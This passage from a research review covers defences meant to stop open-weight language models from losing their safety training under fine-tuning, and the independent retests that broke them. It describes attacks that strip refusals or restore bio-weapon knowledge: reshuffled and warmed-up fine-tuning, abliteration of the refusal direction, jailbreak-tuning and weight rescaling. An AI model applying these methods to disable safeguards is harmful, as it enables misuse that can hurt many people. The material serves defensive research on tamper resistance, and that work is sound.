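A different group of methods, from 2025, accepts that an attacker may succeed in changing the model and tries to make the result useless. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argued that erasing particular harmful knowledge cannot work for long, because a model that is good at learning will quickly learn it again. CTRAP, short for collapse trap, attacks that general ability instead. Its objective is

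$$\min_{\theta} \; \ell(\theta; D_{\text{safe}}) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\left(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\; D_{\text{general}}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary safety training, with some helpful conversations mixed in. The second simulates one step of harmful training and then measures how close the model is to collapse. The collapse loss is low when the model gives a high probability to one fixed token, such as "error", whatever the conversation is about. The model should behave normally at release, but each harmful update should push it closer to only repeating that token.

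In one example, the team asked the attacked model for the worst curse words in the United States. Its answer began with "There are no" and then repeated "error" over and over. Models protected by the other methods gave lists of curse words.

The attacks used between 100 and 500 harmful examples and no harmless ones. On average across these attacks, the harmful score fell from 39.4% to 5.2% for Gemma 2 9B, from 22.4% to 1.5% for Qwen2 7B, and from 34.2% to 10.4% for Llama 2 7B. The models were also fine-tuned on clean data for film reviews, news classification and school mathematics, and their average accuracy on each task was within a percentage point of that of ordinary models. In mathematics, though, Qwen lost 3 points and Gemma gained 3.1.

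Yi and colleagues say that the collapse loss rises during a harmful attack, but by their formula it should fall as the model comes to produce only "error". The sample answer does show a collapse, so their explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

SEAM links harmful and harmless learning more directly. As Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe it, SEAM minimises

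$$\text{sim}\left(\nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}}),\; \nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{benign}})\right)$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. He's team had used a related comparison of gradients to find harmless examples that weaken refusals. SEAM tries to make the two gradients oppose each other, so that every step towards harmful answers is a step away from good answers to ordinary questions. If both gradients have length 2 and their similarity is −0.5, a harmful training step of size 0.1 raises the harmless loss by about $0.1 \times 2 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. SEAM also trains the model to find harmful answers unlikely and refusals likely. According to Kuo and colleagues, SEAM relies on this training on refusals to preserve the model's usefulness, and has no separate term that rewards good answers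 to harmless questions.

SDD (self-degraded defence) teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with well-written but unrelated text, without using gradients from a simulated attack. The idea is that undoing this habit through harmful fine-tuning will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Collapse would be a good outcome when a criminal fine-tunes the model, but a bad one for a company whose data accidentally includes a few harmful examples. Tamirisa's team noticed a similar problem with TAR. Attacks that failed to recover the blocked knowledge usually damaged the model's other knowledge, so honest users would have to keep blocked material out of their own data.

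### The cost in computing

All these methods make safety training slower because each update needs extra passes through the model. Huang's team measured several of them in one experiment with Llama 2 7B.

| Safety training | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 hours | 49.3 GB |
| Vaccine | 1.06 hours | 50.5 GB |
| Booster | 1.86 hours | 57.9 GB |
| RepNoise | 2.69 hours | 72.5 GB |

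Fine-tuning for one customer took 0.10 hours in this experiment, so Booster's extra training time equals about 13 customer jobs, which is little for a busy hosted provider. But the team used only 5,000 safe answers. Safety training on a much larger dataset would already take much longer, and Booster would triple or quadruple that time.

CTRAP's safety training took 2.8 times as long as usual and needed another 6.7 gigabytes of memory. TAR needs far more computation. It simulates 48,000 steps of attack, in 750 rounds of 64 steps, and Tamirisa's team used eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each for a model with 8 billion parameters. They listed the computation needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

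Even the less demanding methods can need more memory than small research groups have. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) criticised Vaccine for the memory it needs to store activations, gradients and disturbances for every layer. Its own method disturbs only selected layers, which Huang and colleagues say makes training possible on consumer graphics cards.

### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Since Vaccine protects activations and Booster protects weights, the two might work better together. Huang's team tested the combination in 2024, using only 500 safe answers for the safety training. The harmful score, averaged over five sizes of fine-tuning dataset, was 62.1% with Vaccine, 45.1% with Booster and 41.2% with both. Task accuracy was 0.7 points lower with both than with Booster alone.

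Researchers were still pursuing the idea in September 2026, when Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, tested a hybrid called VaccineBooster. Each update uses the gradient

$$g = g_s + \lambda\left(g_h - \tilde g_h\right)$$

where $g_s$ is the gradient for safe answers under Vaccine's disturbance, and $g_h$ and $\tilde g_h$ are the harmful gradients before and after Booster's simulated step. This takes about four passes through the model instead of one. The team trained Llama 2 7B in this way and then fine-tuned it on 500 harmful examples.

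| Method | Moderation score after attack (lower is safer) | Refusal rate after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 0.411 | 30% |
| Booster only | 0.401 | 50% |
| VaccineBooster | 0.315 | 20% |

The hybrid produced the least harmful text, as measured by OpenAI's moderation tool, but it refused least often. Akram and colleagues suggest that disturbing the activations mainly affects what the model writes, while Booster's term mainly affects whether it refuses.

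The evidence for this is very limited, as the paper acknowledges. Each model was tested on ten prompts, so the difference between 20% and 50% is three answers. When the hybrid was trained a second time with the same settings, it refused four of the ten requests instead of two. The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison.

Another problem is that Akram's team set $\lambda$, the strength of Booster's term, to 0.001, while Huang's team had used 5. In the original Booster experiments, the harmful score was 25.6% with $\lambda$ at 0.1, compared with 8.3% at the normal setting. Akram's team used a value a hundred times smaller still, so their "Booster only" model was probably close to one with ordinary safety training.

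## What happened when defences were retested

The people who invented the alignment-stage defences also did most of the early testing, and chose the attacks, training settings and measures of success. From December 2024, other researchers reran these tests and then varied them, and most of the protection disappeared. Some of the changes that defeated a defence were so small that they hardly count as new attacks.

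### Rerunning the original attacks

A group at Princeton and Google posted the first of these retests, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025), in December 2024. The group examined RepNoise and TAR because the teams behind both had said clearly what kind of attacker they were defending against and what would count as failure. It attacked the models that the teams had released only by fine-tuning, as both teams had assumed an attacker would. For TAR, the group used the version meant to lack knowledge of biological weapons, since the TAR team had reported only marginal success with refusals.

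The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the attacker's training examples. The original RepNoise code did not shuffle them, so every run gave the same result. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, keeping the model, data, code and learning rates the same. They got the published numbers without shuffling, but when they shuffled the examples at the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the RepNoise model about as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack.

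TAR failed in the same way. The original paper had reported that two of three fine-tuning attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts with each attack exceeded 60%. The undefended model scores about 70%, and random guessing gives 25%.

The published results for both defences fell within the range of the reruns, so the original teams had measured correctly but only once. An attacker can easily try again, and an attack that works in one run out of five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten runs.

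Qi and colleagues next replaced each team's own training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face. The attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise no longer gave any visible protection. When attacks on TAR failed, the gradients were enormous during the first few steps and the loss rose sharply, probably because the resulting weight changes wrecked the model. TAR's protection seemed to depend on this instability. When the researchers raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, a common way to stabilize training, the attack largely recovered the biology knowledge every time.

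Qi and colleagues consulted both original teams to check that the reimplementations were correct, and tested a second version of the TAR model at the TAR team's request. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) had announced that version on 14 October 2024 in *tamper-resistance*, the code repository for TAR. They said they had found contamination in a dataset meant to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, and asked people to use the new model for evaluations. The results above are for this corrected model.

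Tamirisa and colleagues conclude that TAR is the first method to be robust under the testing "that we consider". This claim is accurate, but it covers only the attacks they considered. In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang also tried other kinds of fine-tuning on TAR. Kuo and colleagues cite the thesis alongside the Princeton study as evidence that such safeguards fail against simple variations.

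### Whether the knowledge had gone

RepNoise and TAR were both designed to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues proposed checking this by training the model on data that does not contain the information. If the information is really gone, this training should not bring it back.

The team fine-tuned the TAR model on the biology text that its inventors had used to preserve harmless knowledge, and accuracy on the weapons questions largely recovered. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. The team tried two sets of these examples, the obedient-persona data from 2023 and the Alpaca records that He's team had found to do unusual damage.

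Qi and colleagues got past the defence in the first version of the TAR model without any training. WMDP is normally scored by which of the letters A, B, C and D the model considers most likely as the first token of its answer, and on this measure the model's accuracy was close to chance. When they put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format, let the model answer in its own words, and had GPT-4o or a person work out which option it had chosen, accuracy rose above 45%. The corrected second version no longer had this weakness, but it was too cautious about harmless biology questions.

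In February 2025, Che, Casper and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Domenic Rosati, who had led the work on RepNoise, was a co-author. The team applied eight methods of removing biology knowledge to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They added the released TAR model, for 65 models in total, then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations.

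To compare the methods before any attack, they gave each model a score that rewards lost weapons knowledge and penalises lost usefulness:

$$S = \frac{(K_0 - K) - (U_0 - U)}{K_0 - 0.25}$$

Here $K_0$ and $K$ are accuracy on the weapons questions before and after the defence, and $U_0$ and $U$ are usefulness, measured half by the conversation test MT-Bench and half by two multiple-choice tests. A perfect method scores 1, and an unchanged model scores 0. Representation rerouting, a method that pushes the activations for harmful text away from their original values, lowered accuracy by 0.44 out of a possible 0.45 and usefulness by 0.01, which gives $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$. TAR lowered accuracy by 0.42 but usefulness by 0.38, so it scored 0.09.

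| Method | Score $S$ | WMDP accuracy before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RMU (random misdirection) | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

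Representation rerouting appeared nearly perfect when tested only with prompts. Fine-tuning attacks using at most 16 weight updates and 128 examples restored more than 30 percentage points of the accuracy that the defences had removed, for every method that kept the model useful. A single update restored more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. Che and colleagues thought this resistance unremarkable in a model that often struggled to write fluent text. Attacks on TAR succeeded in the Princeton study, probably because they ran for up to 1,000 updates. TAR seems to delay the recovery of knowledge without preventing it.

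The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. A company could therefore fine-tune its own closed model to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract from it. However, all the models came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so the relationship may differ in other model families.

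### Steps, examples and dollars

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared defence papers' claims about resistance to harmful training with the results of outside tests. It concluded that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while the best resistance confirmed by outside testers is around several hundred training steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency.

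Steps and examples are different units, and each step normally uses a batch of examples. With 64 in a batch, 20,000 examples take about 312 steps, so a claim of resistance to 20,000 examples could agree with an outside result of 300 steps. *TamperBench* repeats the comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger. For TAR the gap is real in either unit, because its inventors claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and the Princeton team overcame it within 1,000.

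Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether the need for suitable training data is a serious obstacle. It was not one for the 2023 attacks on refusals, which needed 100 examples or fewer, but data containing specialist knowledge might be harder to find. Their co-authors include Dan Hendrycks from the TAR team and Frank Rudzicz from the RepNoise team, so some of the people who developed the defences share this low opinion of current defences.

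### TamperBench

By 2026, it was clear that testing a defence against one attack with one set of training settings showed little about how well it worked. *TamperBench*, which appeared at a data-mining conference in August 2026, automatically searches for the attacker's best settings. Its team was larger than SafeTuneBed's and also included Hossain.

The team tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with a published defence applied. Two attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data to represent accidental damage, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Two more used the same methods with harmful data, and a fifth used harmful data in several languages. Three were kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the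 tricks of jailbreak prompts. The last disturbed the model's internal representations while it was answering, without changing its weights.

For every pair of model and attack, the program tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that solved

$$\max_{c} \; H(\theta_c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\theta_c) \ge 0.9\, U(\theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the model before the attack, $\theta_c$ is the model after an attack with settings $c$, $H$ is the mean StrongREJECT score and $U$ is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. An attack therefore counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original accuracy.

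Without this cap, the search could select attacks that badly damaged the model. The best full fine-tuning attack on Qwen3-8B, for example, reduced its MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The team measured accuracy on only 560 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points at an accuracy of 45%. The cap allows a loss of 4.5 points, so sampling error may have determined whether some attacks near the cap counted.

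All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the attack that damaged them most. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 models, with a mean score of 0.84, but it was only slightly more effective than full fine-tuning (0.82) or LoRA (0.81) on harmful data. A smaller set of tests suggested that larger models aren't more resistant. After LoRA with 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model.

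Assistant training had some effect on how harmful models became after an attack, but the direction varied by model family. The assistant versions of Qwen3 ended up slightly less harmful than the pretrained versions. For Qwen3-4B, harmfulness averaged 0.76 across malicious attacks for the assistant and 0.84 for the pretrained model. In the Llama family, the assistants tended to be slightly more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

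The published defences made little difference. CRL, which extends representation rerouting, lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious attacks it scored 0.85, the same as no defence. The TAR model released by its inventors lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The attacker also had to preserve only 90% of this lower MMLU-Pro score.

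The team then applied seven defences from scratch to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers. TAR lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, CRL, SDD and a fourth method, the score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Targeted Vaccine and another method lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is worse than guessing, and the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

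This was a harsh test for methods often designed with a weaker attacker in mind. The researchers therefore tried a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences, Booster and TAR, against it. They then searched for the attacker's best settings against each tuned defence. Tuned Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama 3 8B. Tuned TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama assistant.

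Tuning also usually reduced the damage to ordinary ability. Booster lowered the Llama assistant's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 14 points before tuning and by 8 after. But every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength attack.

### Abliteration

The strongest attacks in these tests generally involved further training. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to train the model at all. They used abliteration, which builds on an earlier finding that refusal in many models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. Abliteration removes that direction from the model's weights. It needs much less computing than fine-tuning, and free tools had made it popular well before anyone tested it against these defences.

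The team trained SEAM and TAR versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests. On BeaverTails, abliteration raised the attack success rate from 2% to 73% against SEAM and from 5% to 26% against TAR. Without either defence, it rose from 13% to 85%. SEAM is designed so that training on harmful data damages the model, but abliteration involves no such training, so it never triggers the damage.

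These rates count an attack on a request as successful if any of the 96 settings the attacker tries produces a harmful answer. The paper also gives results for fewer attempts, where the difference between the two defences is clearer.

| Settings tried on each BeaverTails request | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 5% |
| One, chosen at random | 4% | 5% |
| One, chosen by testing on other requests | 58% | 6% |
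| Ten, chosen by testing on other requests | 70% | 15% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

Abliteration clearly defeats SEAM, because one well-chosen setting accounts for most of the increase in attack success. Against TAR, using one such setting raises success by only one percentage point, and almost all of the increase comes from repeated attempts. Some of that increase may come from grading errors. If a judge misclassified one refusal in 500 as a harmful answer and its errors were independent, 96 attempts would produce at least one false success for about 17% of requests.

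TAR did worse on the AdvBench requests, where abliteration raised the rate from 4% to 62%. On HarmBench, the paper gives 33% in one table and 77% in another for what appears to be the same search. The TAR model also differed slightly from the original, because Kuo's team simulated 4 to 16 attack steps in each training round, compared with the 64 that Tamirisa's team had simulated.

TAR's resistance again came with a loss of ability. MMLU accuracy was 68.0% for the undefended model, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Abliteration changed these figures by at most 1.5 points, so the attacker kept nearly all the ability that remained after the defence was applied.

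*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, argues more generally that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than they would need to train it.

### Defences against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues' abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) includes abliteration in the simulated attacks. At each training step, ART abliterates a copy of the model, measures the probability that the copy assigns to harmful answers, and changes the original model's weights to lower that probability. A second term in the loss keeps the original model's answers close to the desired ones.

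On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded 77% of the time with or without it. Adding ART to TAR lowered the success rate from 83% to 67% for abliteration and from 50% to 43% for fine-tuning. This is some progress, but an attacker who can choose between the two methods still succeeds on two thirds of requests. The results also depend heavily on the set-up, since abliteration succeeded against TAR alone 83% of the time here but only 26% of the time in the main experiment.

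In November 2026, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, took a different approach. An attacker finds the refusal direction by comparing the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. ART leaves this difference in place and trains refusals to survive the attack. INSEP, which comes from the bank J.P. Morgan, tries to remove the difference itself by reducing

$$d = \frac{(\mu_H - \mu_B)^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

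where $\mu_H$ and $\mu_B$ are the average positions of harmful and harmless requests along the refusal direction, and $\sigma_H^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances. If the averages are 6 units apart and each variance is 2, then $d = 36/4 = 9$. Moving the averages to within 1 unit of each other brings $d$ down to 0.25, and the two groups overlap so much that the direction tells the attacker little. The model can't cheat by shrinking all its activations, because that would leave the ratio unchanged. Further terms in the training loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, so the model has to base its refusals on something else.

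The researchers compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used four attacks of the abliteration type and one that starts the model's answer with compliant words. They trained each defence three times and repeated most of the attacks with different seeds. Their overall score multiplies three quantities:

$$(1 - \text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\, \text{directness},\, 1 - \text{over-refusal}) \times \min\left(1, \frac{\text{MMLU}}{\text{MMLU}_0}\right)$$

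Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and $\text{MMLU}_0$ is the original model's accuracy. A defence that cuts harm to 0.05 but makes half the model's answers go off topic scores at most $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$, about the same as the undefended models' average of 0.469. The measure was needed because one defence reduced harm on a small Llama model to 0.003 but made the model refuse 86% of the harmless requests in the test.

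INSEP averaged 0.799, representation rerouting 0.563, ART 0.556 and Booster 0.474. Every defence except INSEP did worse than no defence on at least one model. The comparison is a bit unfair to ART, because Brugere and colleagues tested it alone and Kuo's team had proposed it mainly as an addition to other defences.

INSEP's lead is large, but its developers ran the test themselves, as RepNoise's and TAR's developers once did. They did not test harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat, or an attacker who searches for a new direction in the defended model. The requests their attackers used to find the refusal direction also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. An attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model, search for a new direction, or use different requests.

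### Why the first tests looked better

Averaging partly explains why the TAR defence had looked stronger than it was. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, the main result was a mean over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which the TAR team itself had found to break the defence. If LoRA brought accuracy to 60% and every other attack brought it to 30%, the mean would be 32%. The defence would look successful, even though an attacker could reach 60% by choosing LoRA.

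The attacks in these tests were also chosen in advance. A defender who trains against one list of attacks and tests against a similar list learns little about whether the defence would withstand someone who studies it and designs an attack for it. The same problem had already appeared in research on fooling image classifiers, where, according to Qi and colleagues, defences published at leading conferences have repeatedly failed after slight changes to the attack, and still do. Qi and colleagues found their own best attack on TAR by looking at how the training runs failed, which anyone with the weights could have done.

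A test can overrate a defence by trying only one learning rate for the attack, or underrate it by leaving the defence at its default settings. Most of the retests tuned only the attack. When Brugere's team tuned the defences on Qwen2.5-7B, overall scores rose by up to 0.32, and representation rerouting reached 0.763. Tuning also improved Booster in TamperBench, although no tuning helped it against the strong attack.

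Tamirisa's team reported that TAR lowered accuracy on MMLU. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test that needs only a letter for each answer, so it can't show that a model has trouble writing a paragraph. That loss of ability became obvious when Che's team used a conversation test.

A low harm score can mean that a model refuses, that it no longer knows the answer, or that the prompt failed to elicit it. Fine-tuning on unrelated text and abliteration both add little or no harmful knowledge, so if harmful answers reappear afterwards, the model must have retained the knowledge. Kuo and colleagues think that robust protection will require removing that knowledge. One way is to keep it out of the pretraining data.

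### Where a weaker standard may be enough

Qi and colleagues suggest that inventors of defences make limited claims, naming the kinds of training covered, and then test thoroughly within those limits with several seeds and standard software. They give the example of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a buyer can decide whether that is enough.

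A modest standard makes most sense for accidental harm. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents isn't trying to defeat the safeguards and will not run the job 40 times to find the most harmful result. CRL's reduction in harm after harmless training has some value for this company, as does Booster's result with 2% harmful data if it holds for the company's model. A hosted provider, which controls the training settings, could also rely on such a defence. The defences still need testing for accidental harm, since RepNoise failed after training on 100 harmless examples, although researchers had chosen those examples for the damage they do.

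A weaker standard might also be acceptable for minor harms, if the extra effort deters most people who would otherwise misuse a model on a whim. It is much less useful when a model could help someone build a biological weapon, because a single determined attacker is enough to cause the harm, and the first person to remove the safeguards can share the altered model with everyone else.

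## The return to open-weight models

By the autumn of 2026, downloadable models were again central to arguments about AI safety. They had become much more capable, which fits the timing well. Two other reasons fit it less well: nobody can control how people train weights they have downloaded, and hosted fine-tuning was shrinking after OpenAI began to close its service.

### What changed and what did not

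*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones, citing estimates from 2024. By October 2026 the gap was only a few months, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026), though closed models still held the top eight places on one leaderboard. Closed models had improved a great deal over that period, so an open-weight model a few months behind them could do far more than its predecessors. One example was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Anthropic argued the next month that the model posed a major cyberattack risk because anyone could download and modify it.

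Developers' lack of control over downloaded weights is a weaker explanation for the shift, because they had no more control in 2023, when Lermen and colleagues pointed this out. The decline of hosted fine-tuning came too late to start the shift. OpenAI announced its restrictions in May 2026, nine months after the two studies that best represent the newer work on open weights. Research on open-weight models had also never stopped. The defenses RepNoise and TAR date from 2024, and the retests that defeated them appeared between December 2024 and February 2025.

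The bigger change was in the approach. Earlier defences tried to make a model's refusals, or its unlearning of a subject, survive further training, and they kept failing. The two studies of August 2025 assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals. One tried to ensure that the model had little dangerous knowledge to reveal, and the other measured how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.

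### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien's team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, the team first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 70B listed key terms from 24,453 documents on biological threats and related subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, went straight into the training set. A small classifier then checked the others and removed those it classified as being about the unwanted subjects. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those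 in a shorter final phase.

WMDP, the benchmark used to test TAR, was easy to game. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on its biology questions, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a second version of the test, in which they rated each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They showed no overall loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

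The attack trained the models on the same 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted the attack better than models protected by circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting) in nearly every comparison, and overcoming their protection took more than ten times as much training. Training on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge. This is a clear advance on RepNoise, which had failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

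The result has limits, most of which the team acknowledges. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as assistants, and the tests were all multiple choice. The list of filtered terms came from the same benchmark as the test, so the filter suited the test unusually well. A developer worried about many kinds of harm would have to define each one and would probably draw the boundaries less accurately.

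Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. The team wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper for the model could also read it without the model's help. That reduces the concern about simple facts, though less so for a model that can combine many papers into a plan.

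Filtering training data also does not seem to prevent harmful behaviour. A model needs particular facts to explain a laboratory technique, but it can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without specialist knowledge. The team attacked another group's models, whose training data had been cleaned of toxic text, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Filtering therefore offers little protection against attacks like those of autumn 2023, which only had to stop the model from refusing. It might limit what the model can say about a few specialist subjects after such an attack.

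### How much protection filtering gives

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that an attacker needed about ten thousand steps to recover the lost performance, and estimate that one such run costs around $50. O'Brien's team accepts that computing is not a major obstacle but argues that data might be. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute.

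Maiwald's team tested a case where the data removed from training is easy to get. Protein language models learn to predict missing parts of a protein's sequence, and researchers use them to estimate how mutations affect the protein. The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. This made the largest model noticeably worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but not in others. Fine-tuning it on the missing sequences, which come from a public database, restored its performance for $47 to $79. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models and cost more to undo, but almost anyone could afford even the highest price.

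Two studies with language models used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a page could lose a medical phrase and keep the rest. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

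Filtering's advantage under attack varied more with the type of filtering. Undoing token filtering took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing RMU, a method that removes knowledge after pretraining. Undoing document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as many. These results support the finding in *Deep Ignorance* that filtering is harder to undo, but not the size of the advantage it reported, although the two studies used different models, subjects and measures of recovery.

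Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and refused ordinary requests no more often. The document-filtered model refused medical questions and ordinary requests at similar rates. Developers who want a model to lack knowledge of a subject and also refuse questions about it may therefore need to filter tokens rather than whole documents.

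Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and used the removed documents as a warning signal. Ordinary pretraining changes the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the filtered data. After every 50 such steps, their method takes one step the other way on medical text. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, that step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

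where $\eta$ is the current learning rate and $c$, usually 5, sets the strength. The plus sign makes medical text harder to predict, and the ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects.

With document filtering alone, a model with about a billion parameters needed to train on 0.10 million tokens of medical text before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. With token filtering it needed 0.23 million tokens, and with the new method it needed 2.09 million. This is a big improvement, about twenty times the resistance of document filtering, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining.

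The gap between 0.10 million tokens here and 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* is partly due to a difference in measurement. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers, and so predict their text better, without learning enough medicine to answer questions. On medical questions, the new method also stayed ahead of document filtering until the end of the attack, but by then it was level with token filtering. The improvement may therefore be smaller for the knowledge needed to answer questions, which matters more.

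### The same model written differently

In October 2026, the group behind RepNoise raised the most serious objection to *Deep Ignorance*. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's lack of information is weak evidence of how fast it can learn. They rewrote the weights of O'Brien's released models so that every answer stayed the same but the models could be trained at a different speed.

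Language models decide which earlier words to attend to by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying all the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing all the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves the product unchanged. In a simplified case with one query weight $q$ and one key weight $k$, a small training step changes the product by an amount proportional to

$$q^2 + k^2$$

When a model multiplies two weights together, a small gradient step changes their product in proportion to the sum of their squares. If both weights are 1, that sum is 2. Multiplying one weight by 8 and dividing the other by 8 leaves the product unchanged but raises the sum to about 64, so a step with the same learning rate changes the product about 32 times as much. An attacker can rescale the weights this way in one pass through them, without any data.

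The team trained the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP's biology questions for 293 steps, and repeated each run with three random seeds.

| Model | Rescaling ($\alpha$) | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
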